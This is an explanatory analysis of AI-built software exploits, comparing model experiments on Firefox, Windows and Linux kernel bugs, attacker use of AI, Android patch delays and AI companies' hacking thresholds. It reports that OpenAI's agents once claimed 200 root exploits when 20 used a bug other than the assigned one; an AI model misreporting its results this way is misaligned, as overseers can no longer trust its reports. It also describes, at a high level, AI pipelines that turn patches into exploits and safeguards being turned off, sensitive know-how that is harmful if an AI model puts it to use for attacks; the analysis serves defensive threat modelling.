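Anthropic tested its Claude models on known bugs, using 18 security fixes for Firefox and 21 for the Windows kernel (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, built eight working exploits from each set.

Firefox has a patch gap too, because Mozilla publishes a fix in its source code before releasing the browser version that contains it. For these 18 bugs, the median gap was 19 days. The model received the changed code, a severity rating, and copies of Firefox's JavaScript engine from before and after the fix. The researchers removed Mozilla's tests for the fixes, since a test can show how to trigger the bug.

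Mythos Preview triggered 14 of the 18 bugs. Its first working exploit took just under an hour and its last about 12 hours. The researchers ran each task three times and counted the fastest success. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic offered to the public, produced two exploits, but only with its safeguards against such work turned off. The exploits attacked the JavaScript engine outside the full browser, so an attacker would still need to escape the browser's sandbox and then exploit the kernel.

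The Windows test was closer to the Android one because all 21 bugs allowed local privilege escalation. Microsoft does not publish the Windows source code, so the model worked from the compiled files before and after each fix, an approximate reconstruction of the code, and Microsoft's short advisory. Starting from an account with few privileges, it triggered 18 of the bugs within six hours and took full control of the system with eight. No other model in the test completed an exploit. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in model fees, about $2,000 each.

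All 21 bugs were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have reproduced published exploits from training. Microsoft had rated 14 as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14.

The Windows result matters for phones because an agent could compare closed-source driver files from two firmware updates in much the same way. However, Microsoft publishes the names of the functions in its files, and an agent studying a phone driver may not have function names to work from.

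Anthropic had also tested Mythos Preview on Linux in April. The test started with 100 CVEs, which were narrowed to 40, and the model produced exploits for more than half of those. Shehada and Qian's agents exploited 17 of 38 bugs, a slightly lower share, but they had to work from inside Android's app sandbox.

### OpenAI's search for new bugs

Mythos Preview could also find new bugs. SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* describes a 17-year-old flaw in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, an operating system similar to Linux in design but otherwise unrelated to it. The model found and exploited the flaw without human guidance after the first instruction. However, several common defences did not apply to that flaw, and one case is little evidence of the usual cost.

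OpenAI's search covered far more bugs. In mid-October 2026, its security team ran the agents on what was then the latest Linux kernel, using a model OpenAI had not yet released, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026).

One group of agents picked out security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. A second group read that code and listed 2,308 possible bugs within 12 hours. Other agents then tried to trigger each bug on a virtual machine and succeeded with 1,724. Agents wrote exploits for the most promising bugs, and these exploits had to work on a common desktop version of Linux with its standard protections on. They produced 1,169 exploits that gave an ordinary user root access. Some exploits used the same bug, and OpenAI counted 948 distinct bugs in all. The whole run cost $1,213,430 in model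 fees.

The agents' reports of success were not always reliable. In an earlier run they claimed 200 root exploits, but human reviewers found that 20 of them used an unknown bug instead of the assigned one. OpenAI then added an independent check of which bug each exploit used, similar to one Shehada and Qian had used.

#### Were all 948 bugs unknown?

Probably not all of the 948 Linux kernel bugs that OpenAI's model found were new. When OpenAI finished its analysis, ten days after the run began, 61 of the bugs had been fixed in Linux, 43 had fixes waiting, and people were reporting and discussing another 299 in public. TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* also concluded that some were not new. But Hackaday's *This Week In Security* interpreted the same figures as bugs that other people had found, separate from OpenAI's 948.

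If the first interpretation is right, 545 of the bugs were still not public after ten days. Some of the other 403 may also have been unknown when the agents found them, and OpenAI's reports to Linux developers may have made some of them public. Either way, the agents didn't start from a fix, so the run is a fair test of searching for bugs without one.

#### A harder version of Linux

OpenAI also ran its agents on an adapted version of kernelCTF, Google's exploit contest, which uses a hardened kernel that exposes fewer features to attackers. In 112 hours, the agents produced 21 root exploits for $32,936, or about $1,570 each. The contest had accepted 26 zero-day exploits of this kind in 2026. OpenAI estimated that its 21 would earn about $1.5 million if Google accepted them.

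Very few of those exploits would probably work on Android, since only about ten of the roughly 130 bugs exploited in kernelCTF were candidates for rooting a phone. At that rate, one or two of OpenAI's 21 would be candidates, and each would cost between $16,000 and $33,000. This is a crude estimate, and an attacker interested in phones could lower the cost by searching only code that an Android app can reach. But it suggests that a new Android exploit made with the same system would cost far more than $1,279.

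Skilled people were also using AI less automatically. STAR Labs' *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days* (2026) describes how a researcher preparing a Linux exploit for a hacking contest used AI to help find the bug, trigger it and improve the exploit's timing. The AI sped up the work but had "clear blind spots", and the researcher's judgement was still crucial for fine-tuning. The account dates from July, three months before OpenAI's large run with a newer model.

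### Why the costs can't be ranked

| Test | Target | Defences | Starting information | Model | Model fees per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shehada and Qian, known bugs | Android kernel, from an app | Android's normal defences | Linux fix and kernel source code | GPT-5.6 Sol | $1,692 |
| Xiao and colleagues, known bugs | Windows Server 2025 kernel, from a limited account | Windows kernel defences | Compiled files before and after the fix, and the advisory | Claude Mythos Preview | About $2,000 |
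| OpenAI, July 2026, new bugs | Linux kernel | Probably as in October | Kernel source code | GPT-5.6 Sol | About $3,100 |
| OpenAI, October 2026, new bugs | Linux kernel, from an ordinary user account | Standard desktop protections | Kernel source code | Unreleased OpenAI model | $1,279 |
| OpenAI, kernelCTF, new bugs | Hardened Linux kernel | Extra protections and fewer reachable features | Kernel source code | Unreleased OpenAI model | About $1,570 |

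The closest comparison is between the two tests that used GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, OpenAI's July run produced 166 root exploits for $513,690. Shehada and Qian paid a little over half as much per exploit, on a target with tighter restrictions. This is the best sign in the table that a published fix saves attackers money, but the teams differed in their methods and in how they chose bugs.

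By October, OpenAI's cost per exploit had fallen by almost 60%. The new model probably explains much of the drop, although OpenAI may also have improved the rest of its system. This three-month change was larger than the difference in cost between the known and new bugs that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited, so any ranking based on these figures could soon be out of date.

Xiao and colleagues assigned the model 21 specific Windows bugs, while OpenAI's agents could skip difficult bugs and choose the most promising of 1,724, which should lower the cost of each success. Shehada and Qian's average also depended on their spending limit for each bug.

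OpenAI's total includes the cost of writing patches and demonstrating 291 information leaks, work that an attacker would skip. None of the figures includes the salaries of the people who built and supervised the systems. OpenAI's researchers reviewed every exploit and patch before reporting a bug, and an attacker would not need to be as careful.

### What a patch still saves an attacker

A patch shows an attacker where the bug is, but this helps less when agents can list more than 2,000 possible bugs in 12 hours. In Shehada and Qian's experiment, 92% of the model fees went to writing exploits for bugs the agents could already trigger. An attacker has to do this work whether the bug is known or new.

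A patch also confirms that the bug is real, so an attacker avoids paying to investigate false leads. OpenAI's agents could not reproduce about a quarter of their candidate bugs, and each failed attempt cost money. Even this saving may be modest. TechRadar reports that only 3% of those failures came from a mistaken analysis by the model. Some of the others may be real bugs that are hard to trigger.

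Small attackers probably benefit most. Someone with a few thousand dollars can pick one promising fix and work on the bug it closes, without building a system to search millions of lines of code and sort the results. OpenAI said sorting the candidate bugs was harder than finding them. It also expects that within a few years frontier models will find most of the bugs in a project, while weaker models may be able to exploit them once they are public. A patch could therefore help attackers who have no access to the best models.

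An attacker using a known bug has limited time because a fix is already on the way. Attackers had a median of 19 days before the fixed version of Firefox came out, compared with about six months on Pixel phones. A new bug has no fix yet, but it may not stay secret for long if several teams are searching the same code with AI. If OpenAI's 948 bugs included the 403 publicly known ones, more than 40% of its finds were public within ten days.

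Bugs that defenders find also become known bugs as soon as developers fix them. Anthropic found a flaw in Linux's networking code that could give a remote attacker root access to some servers, and Claude wrote an exploit to demonstrate it. Linux developers released fixes in mid-October 2026, but Ubuntu and Red Hat still listed their systems as vulnerable on October 31, according to Hackaday. By then, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins had seen scans that appeared to be looking for vulnerable servers, but Hackaday had seen no mass attacks.

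### What attackers have done with AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale against a popular web-based tool for managing computer systems, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The exploit bypassed the second login step, but the attacker still needed a valid username and password.

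Google was highly confident that AI had helped find the bug and write the exploit. The script had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and a made-up severity score, all typical of a language model. Google told the tool's maker about the bug and may have prevented the attack. The criminals' own mistakes probably hindered the attack too, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The bug was a faulty assumption about whom the program should trust. Language models are good at spotting such errors, and exploiting one does not require the careful control of memory that most kernel exploits need. This case is therefore good evidence that criminals use AI to find new bugs, but weak evidence that they can use it to find new bugs in a phone's kernel.

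Google has also seen attackers use AI on known bugs. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse different CVEs and check exploits for them. In November, Google reported finding a system called exploit_agent on an attacker's exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes how the system compared versions of popular web applications from before and after a patch, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and launched it without human involvement.

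The server also held stolen data, and its operator seemed interested in French media and education websites. But NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* reports that Google did not establish that an exploit written by the system had been used to steal the data. A comment in one of the server's files called the system a "pilot".

In late August, researchers used AI to produce working exploits within a day for two bugs in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Four days later, an attacker, probably also using AI, attacked hundreds of organisations through PaperCut, according to OKDIARIO's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.

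Attackers can move this quickly without AI. One group exploited a bug in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). An AI agent had found the bug for defenders, but Google did not report that the attackers used AI.

AI also produces many exploits that don't work. After two patches for the programming language PHP came out on October 21, hundreds of faulty exploits appeared online, and researchers had to check them one by one.

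#### Are known bugs driving the increase?

Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities across all products in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in the whole of 2025. TechRadar's *It is possible that threat actors are finding it more accessible* (2026) gives the monthly averages as 18 in 2026 and 10.5 the year before. Zero-days rose from 8 a month to 11, so n-days rose from about 2.5 to 7. Google suggested that attackers may have found AI more useful for exploiting n-days quickly than for discovering zero-days, but the counts don't show which attackers used AI.

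The zero-day average also includes a jump in August, when Google counted 22. The previous seven months must have averaged only about nine a month. August may have been an unusual month or the start of a faster rise.

Google had seen no zero-day attacks using any of the roughly 5,000 Linux kernel CVEs from the period it studied, according to IlSoftware.it's *L'AI sta raddoppiando le falle software scoperte*, but investigators can miss such attacks.

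#### No confirmed case on Android

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of attackers using AI to write an exploit for an Android bug. The exploits that Google has linked to AI targeted web applications and other software used by organisations.

Attackers have also used AI in Android malware to operate the phone without a person guiding each step. PROMPTSPY, first identified by the security company ESET, sends a description of what is on the phone's screen to Google's Gemini model, which returns places to tap or swipe. The malware then carries out those gestures, which can, for example, keep it in the list of recent apps. This does not involve a kernel exploit or root access. Google found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its Play store.

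Investigators could also fail to recognise that AI wrote an Android exploit. Google identified AI's role in the May case partly from comments the criminals left in the script. If a spyware vendor removed such comments and shipped only compiled code, investigators would have much less evidence of AI's role.

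## Whether threat models should put known bugs before new ones

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, how, and which defences would stop them. Anyone writing one for Android phones now has to decide whether AI makes known bugs or new ones more urgent. In most of the attacks below, the fix was already public.

| Attacker | Bug | Fix public upstream | Attack | Fix in Android bulletin |
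|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSO Group's customers (suspected) | CVE-2019-2215, binder | February 2018 | Suspected by late summer 2019 | October 2019 |
| Cytrox's customers | CVE-2021-1048, epoll | September 2020 | October 2021 | November 2021 |
| Criminals behind AbstractEmu | CVE-2019-2215, binder | February 2018 | Reported October 2021 | October 2019 |
| Customer of an unnamed spyware vendor | CVE-2022-38181, Mali GPU | October 2022 | November 2022 | April 2023 (Pixel phones: January) |
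| User of Variston's software | CVE-2022-22706, Mali GPU | January 2022 | December 2022 | June 2023 |
| User of Variston's software | CVE-2023-0266, sound driver | March 2021, for the half used | December 2022 | May 2023 |
| Serbian authorities, with Cellebrite's tool | CVE-2024-43047, Qualcomm DSP | October 2024 | December 2023 | After the October 2024 fix |
| Cellebrite's customers | CVE-2024-53104, USB webcam | November 2024 | Mid-2024 and December 2024 | February 2025 |
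| Unknown | CVE-2026-21385, Qualcomm chips | From January 2026 | Reported March 2026 | March 2026 |
| Criminals behind NoVoice | 22 exploits for old bugs | By 2021 | Reported March 2026 | 2016 to 2021 |

In five of the ten rows, attackers used the bug after the upstream fix but before the Android bulletin listed it, so most owners had no update to install. The two criminal campaigns came even later and worked on phones whose owners had skipped updates or whose makers had stopped supplying them. The DSP bug was a zero-day when the Serbian authorities used it, and the webcam bug went from zero-day to n-day while Cellebrite's customers were still using it.

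The Qualcomm bug from 2026 is harder to classify, because attackers may have started using it before or after the first fixes. Computer Weekly's *Zero-day in Android phone chips under active attack* reports that the bug affected more than 200 chipsets, that Google's Android security team told Qualcomm about it in December 2025, and that fixes began to roll out in January. In March, Google warned of possible targeted attacks but gave no details.

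These rows can't show how common such attacks are, because most of them are cases that became known for their slow fixes.

### What the official counts leave out

The best-known count of exploited bugs covers only zero-days. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 across all products in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Fifteen of the 90 were in mobile operating systems, a category that includes both iOS and Android, compared with 9 in 2024 and 17 in 2023.

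The mobile figure is a rough measure even of zero-day attacks. Several exploit chains found in 2025 used three or more bugs, so a single attack could add at least three to the total. Researchers also recovered more complete chains than in earlier years, when they had sometimes found only one bug from a chain. Longer chains and more complete recovery could therefore explain the rise from 9 to 15, with no increase in attacks.

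The definition of a zero-day is a bigger problem for Android. Charrier and colleagues count a bug as a zero-day if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available. A Linux fix is publicly available as soon as a developer posts it, but a phone owner can't install it. One of the 2025 Android exploit chains used CVE-2025-38352, a bug in the Linux kernel's timers. Whether it was a zero-day depends on when Linux fixed it and whether a Linux fix counts as a patch for Android, and the review discusses neither.

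In its review of 2022, Google called such bugs a "gray area". It had counted the binder and epoll bugs as zero-days but was less sure about the Mali bug CVE-2022-38181, which had an advisory from Arm. It asked readers how to track such cases. Two bugs that left phone owners equally exposed can therefore be classified differently because of how their developers labelled the fixes.

A lower zero-day count can even be a bad sign. The same review listed longer waits for patches and attackers finding n-days good enough among the reasons the count might fall. If every Android attacker switched to known bugs, the zero-day count would fall to zero, but device owners would be no safer.

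A count of zero-days can omit known bugs that an attack depended on, as it would for a chain that Google collected in late 2025. The chain attacked SonicWall appliances, which companies use for remote access. The first bug had a patch from January 2025. The second had a patch from March 2024, which SonicWall had released silently and without a CVE number. Only the third, which gave the attackers root access, was a zero-day.

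No published count shows what share of Android attacks use n-days. Google's figures for 2026 separate n-days from zero-days, but they cover all products. A useful Android count would list every bug in each detected attack, with the date it was fixed upstream and the date the fix reached the target's phone model. Investigators have worked out those dates for a handful of attacks, and even a complete list would miss undetected attacks.

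### Why known bugs might come first

Attackers already use known bugs. The two criminal campaigns in the table used only known bugs, as far as anyone has reported. Variston used an 11-month-old Mali bug on Samsung phones even though it could get iPhone zero-days. Outside phones, Charrier and colleagues found that more Chinese state-linked groups were exploiting bugs soon after disclosure, and that it was taking less time for the same n-day to be in use by several groups. They took this as a sign that the groups might be developing exploits faster and sharing them.

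Attackers can also use a fix to find the bug. Xiao and colleagues called the patch a roadmap, but writing an exploit from one used to be slow. The WannaCry worm, which spread through Windows computers in 2017, appeared 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 flaw in networking equipment, appeared about two weeks after the patch. In 2020, the security company Mandiant analyzed 25 known bugs and found that attackers had needed a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

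Turning patches into exploits was slow mainly because few people could do it. It requires reading unfamiliar code, reconstructing the mistake and getting past the system's defences. Phone makers benefited unintentionally from this shortage of skilled people. Thousands of bugs already fixed in Linux went unexploited on Android, at least partly because the few people able to exploit them had other things to do. An AI agent can now try to exploit one bug after another, including dull and unpromising ones, for a few hundred dollars each.

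Xiao and colleagues wrote that a lone operator without specialised expertise could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiments don't quite show that. The eight Firefox exploits took about 12 hours, and no novices took part. Specialists built the test systems, chose the bugs and set up the target machines. Still, once an expert has built such a system, other people could run it.

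Restricting the strongest models may not prevent this. Shehada and Qian built their Android exploits with GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability one level below the top of its scale, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

### Why new bugs might come first

A zero-day works even on a fully updated phone, but an n-day stops working once the phone gets the fix. This difference matters most to people whom governments want to spy on. In 2025, for the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors than to government espionage groups. These vendors sell to many customers, so more governments can now use zero-days without finding any themselves.

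The argument is weaker on Android than on most systems because, as Shehada and Qian's Pixel results showed, a fully updated phone often still lacks upstream fixes. An attacker may not need a zero-day to get into a new phone, even if its owner installs updates on the first day.

AI has also made it cheaper to find and exploit new bugs. OpenAI's agents did this on Linux at a cost similar to that of exploiting known bugs, though the target was easier than Android. If the costs stay close, a well-funded attacker has less reason to settle for a known bug, since the exploit will stop working once the phone is patched.

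The strongest objection to putting known kernel bugs first is that an attacker who sends a link also needs exploits for the browser and its sandbox. Chrome updates without waiting for the phone maker, so a known Chrome bug usually stays useful for only days or weeks, and the attacker will often need a new one.

Escaping the browser's sandbox is no easier. Charrier and colleagues found that every sandbox escape identified in 2025 used a flaw in the operating system or in software for the device's hardware, rather than in the browser's sandbox itself. One hid malicious data inside an Android notification to take over a privileged system process. Two others attacked software for Adreno and Mali GPUs that runs outside the kernel. An attacker with an easily obtained kernel exploit would still have to find or buy bugs like these. Some of them could be n-days too, because Google had earlier seen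 attackers use known bugs to escape Chrome by the same notification route.

Some attackers don't need a kernel bug, so faster kernel updates wouldn't stop them. Between July 2024 and February 2025, somebody uploaded several malicious image files to VirusTotal, a site that scans suspicious files. The file names suggested that people had received them over WhatsApp. The images exploited CVE-2025-21042, a bug in a Samsung image library. A Samsung service that scans new pictures used this library without a sandbox, so this one bug gave attackers access to every photo and video in the phone's shared storage.

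Finally, Xiao and colleagues pointed out that attackers who have an exploit still have to find their targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Making exploits easier to develop doesn't make these steps easier, although Google expects AI to speed up reconnaissance as well. The steps are harder for a spyware vendor with a chosen target than for criminals who spread malicious apps.

### What a faster exploit adds

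AI's speed matters less for attacks on phones than people often suggest. An agent can finish in hours what took an expert weeks, but attackers already had plenty of time to exploit known bugs before phones received the fixes.

Suppose an attacker starts work on the day a fix becomes public. The exploit is useful from the day it works until the day the phone gets the fix:

usable window = days until the phone is fixed − days needed for weaponization

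Weaponization means turning knowledge of a bug into an exploit that works on real targets. If this takes longer than patching, attackers have no window to use the exploit.

| Days until devices get the fix | Window if weaponization takes 30 days | Window if it takes 1 day | Days gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 181 | 151 | 180 | 29 |
| 60 | 30 | 59 | 29 |
| 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

The 181 days is Shehada and Qian's median for Pixel phones, and one day is slightly more than the median time their agents needed. The 30 days is a round figure based on Mandiant's analysis. The seven-day case is based on Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service for companies, which typically offers a patch to 90% of a fleet's computers within seven days. The remaining 10% are exposed for longer, and computers that have received the patch may not restart to finish installing it until day 11.

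AI adds 29 days of exposure on the phone and 6 in the company fleet. But the phone maker was already so slow that attackers could use the exploit for five months, and AI lengthens that by only 19%. In the fleet, AI creates an opportunity that did not exist before, because a company that patched within a week used to finish before most attackers could exploit the bug.

The calculation is crude because the Pixel median comes from only eight cases and Mandiant's bugs were not Android bugs. Attackers also may not notice a fix on its first day, and they have to adapt the exploit to each phone model.

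#### More exploits and more attackers

The effort each exploit takes has a larger effect, because it limits how many bugs an attacker can work on. Shehada and Qian's 17 exploitable bugs became public over 33 months, about one every 59 days. If a team could weaponize only one in four of them and took 30 days each time, it would have an average of 0.6 working exploits at a time for a phone that gets fixes after 181 days, so it would often have none.

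If AI let the team weaponize all 17 bugs at the old speed of 30 days, the average would rise to 2.6. Cutting the time to one day would then raise it only to 3.0, so most of the gain would come from weaponizing more bugs.

Faster patching would protect phone owners far more than slower exploit writing would. By the same arithmetic, if phones got fixes in 60 days instead of 181, an attacker who could weaponize every bug in a day would have an average of 1.0 working exploits. With fixes in seven days, the average would be 0.1.

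The one-in-four figure is invented. The calculation also assumes that bugs arrive evenly and affect every phone, but ten of the 17 had CVE numbers from 2026, and no single phone had all of them. So the absolute numbers are unreliable, but the comparison between cost and speed holds as long as phones take months to get a fix.

AI also increases the number of attackers who can exploit Android n-days. On phones that get patches slowly, this is the most important part of AI uplift, the extra capability that attackers gain from AI. A surveillance vendor with skilled staff could already exploit a few n-days a year. A small criminal group without kernel experts generally had to copy published exploits, as AbstractEmu's developers did. If that group can now use a model to write an exploit, it can use bugs that have no public exploit, on phones much newer than those it attacked before.

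### How new bugs become known bugs

New bugs become known ones, and a threat model that treats the two as competing priorities misses this. When defenders use AI to find a new Linux bug, developers publish a fix, and attackers can then use the bug as an n-day against every phone that lacks the fix.

The number of fixes is growing. Linux assigned CVE numbers to about 203 bugs a month in 2025 and 559 a month in the first nine months of 2026. By Shehada and Qian's count, the number in code that an Android app might reach rose from about 25 a month to 60. The growth that matters to phones is therefore slightly smaller than the overall growth, but the number still more than doubled. These counts don't show how many of the bugs AI found, and changes in how Linux assigns CVE numbers could explain part of the rise.

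OpenAI's 948 Linux bugs mostly add to this, because its agents began searching in October, after the period that Shehada and Qian studied. Most of these bugs won't be exploitable on Android phones. At the rate in Shehada and Qian's experiment, attackers would get only one or two Android exploits from 948 fixes. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI had already shown that an ordinary Linux user could exploit all 948, but many may depend on features that Android removes or blocks.

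Fixing these bugs is still worthwhile because different people often find the same bug independently, so fixing one attacker's zero-day can disable someone else's exploit too. Google's review of 2022 concluded that this was happening more often. Phones that update quickly clearly benefit. But if a phone won't get the fix for six months, the original attacker keeps the exploit during that time, and everyone else learns about the bug. The fix eventually helps that phone's owner, but until it arrives, more people can be able to attack the phone.

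Exploits also pass from careful attackers to careless ones. In March 2026, Google described Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits. According to Computer Weekly, a spyware vendor's customer used it, then attackers linked to Russian intelligence used it against Ukrainians, and then criminals from China used it in a much broader campaign. Google did not know how the kit had spread but suspected a market for second-hand zero-days. The kit did not work on the latest version of iOS, so its exploits were n-days by the time Google described it. Android's binder bug followed a similar course, though criminals got their exploit from published code.

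A known bug can also lead to a new one, since many zero-days are variants of public bugs. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its GPT-6 Astra model could exploit known bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the model found two previously unknown bugs and used them in an exploit chain. An attacker who uses an agent to exploit n-days may therefore find zero-days too.

Defenders can break the cycle only at the delay before phones get the fix. Shehada and Qian suggested that companies such as Google run the same kind of system on bug reports before a fix is public. Google would then know which reports endanger Android and could prepare a defence in advance. This works only for privately reported bugs that Linux developers have not yet fixed publicly.

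### How AI companies define dangerous hacking ability

The largest AI companies publish thresholds for when a model's abilities require stronger safeguards. The hacking thresholds focus more on new bugs or very large attacks than on known bugs on unpatched devices.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. It could do so by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A model reaches Critical if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. Models at High need safeguards before release, and models at Critical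 also need them during development.

The wording for High could cover n-days, because an unpatched Linux bug on a phone is relevant to an attacker's operations. But OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes the level more narrowly, as covering models that can either develop working zero-day exploits for remote attacks on well-defended systems or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions. A system that turns public fixes into exploits for malicious apps would not clearly meet either description.

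At its Critical level, the framework emphasizes new bugs on the grounds that new attack methods are unpredictable and scarce. They are still unpredictable, but scarcity is a weaker reason now that OpenAI's own agents have found more than a thousand possible Linux bugs in half a day.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those bugs in training, OpenAI then tested it on 20 more recent ones, all serious flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra took control far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing much less text. For the Critical rating, however, OpenAI also relied on experts' tests in which the model found new bugs in a hardened browser and operating system and built working exploit chains.

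OpenAI released Astra, the first model with that rating, on September 3, 2026, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). At first, the company restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its hacking restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said the safeguards must prevent exploits for previously unknown flaws in critical systems and complete attacks on well-protected targets. Astra probably also refuses many requests involving known bugs, but OpenAI did not mention them in its stated goal.

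#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no hacking threshold. The July version lists four dangers: known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. A blog commentary on the company's later risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), pointed out that hacking nevertheless drove more of the changes in that report than anything else.

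Anthropic has studied the n-day problem even though its policy has no threshold for it. The policy covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to humanity's survival, and leaves other harms to the company's rules for users. Anthropic published the Firefox and Windows experiments, which tested directly how quickly a model can exploit a public fix.

#### Google

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also governs Google DeepMind's models, bases its cyber threshold on harm. A model reaches the threshold if it helps attackers enough to cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI, whether the bugs are known or new. In principle, this covers attacks that use the patch gap, since a model that let criminals take over millions of old phones could cross the threshold without finding a zero-day.

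In April 2026, Google also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. It set one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and one for misaligned AI, but none for hacking. The framework says that tests should give early warning of dangerous abilities, but it doesn't list the hacking tests, so readers can't tell whether they include known bugs.

#### Harms below the thresholds

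The attacks in the table would probably fall below all of these thresholds. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Spyware on a few dozen activists' phones, or an app that steals accounts from people in Nigeria or India, can ruin lives without coming close to that. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is more relevant because it includes a lower barrier to entry for attackers, but it too is about large-scale attacks.

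Companies have good reason to reserve their strictest rules for the worst outcomes, but this means a model can stay below the top threshold and still be good enough to exploit phones, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. A more relevant test would give a model recent public fixes and the source code of phones that lack them, then measure the cost of each working exploit. Shehada and Qian have shown that outsiders can run such a test for less than $30,000 in model fees.

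### Which attackers should worry whom

For criminals who spread malicious apps, a threat model should put known bugs first. These criminals already use known bugs, their victims install the app themselves, and more than a billion phones no longer get Android fixes. AI would mainly let them use newer bugs and so reach newer phones. The first clear sign would be a mass-market app with an exploit for a driver or kernel bug that is months old instead of years old.

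Known bugs also come first for small spyware companies and other newcomers. They gain the most from AI because they lack the experts that established vendors employ. So far the evidence comes from researchers' experiments. A newcomer would also need a way onto the phone, so the first to use AI this way may be people who can already persuade a target to install an app.

Police forces and others who hold a seized phone have even more time, since any bug that developers fix after the seizure stays open until the phone gets an update, so it hardly matters to them whether an exploit takes a day or a month to develop. But Shehada and Qian's agents attacked from inside an app, so their results don't show whether agents could also break into a locked phone through its USB port.

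Established spyware vendors and government hackers, by contrast, choose their targets, some of whom update promptly, and a remote attack usually has to start in a browser or messaging app that gets fixes quickly. Anyone protecting a journalist or diplomat with a new phone should therefore plan for zero-days first and look for defences that don't depend on patches, such as Android's Advanced Protection mode. Known kernel and driver bugs are still a close second priority, because a spyware vendor can spend its money on the browser exploit and finish the attack with a bug that the phone maker has had months to fix.
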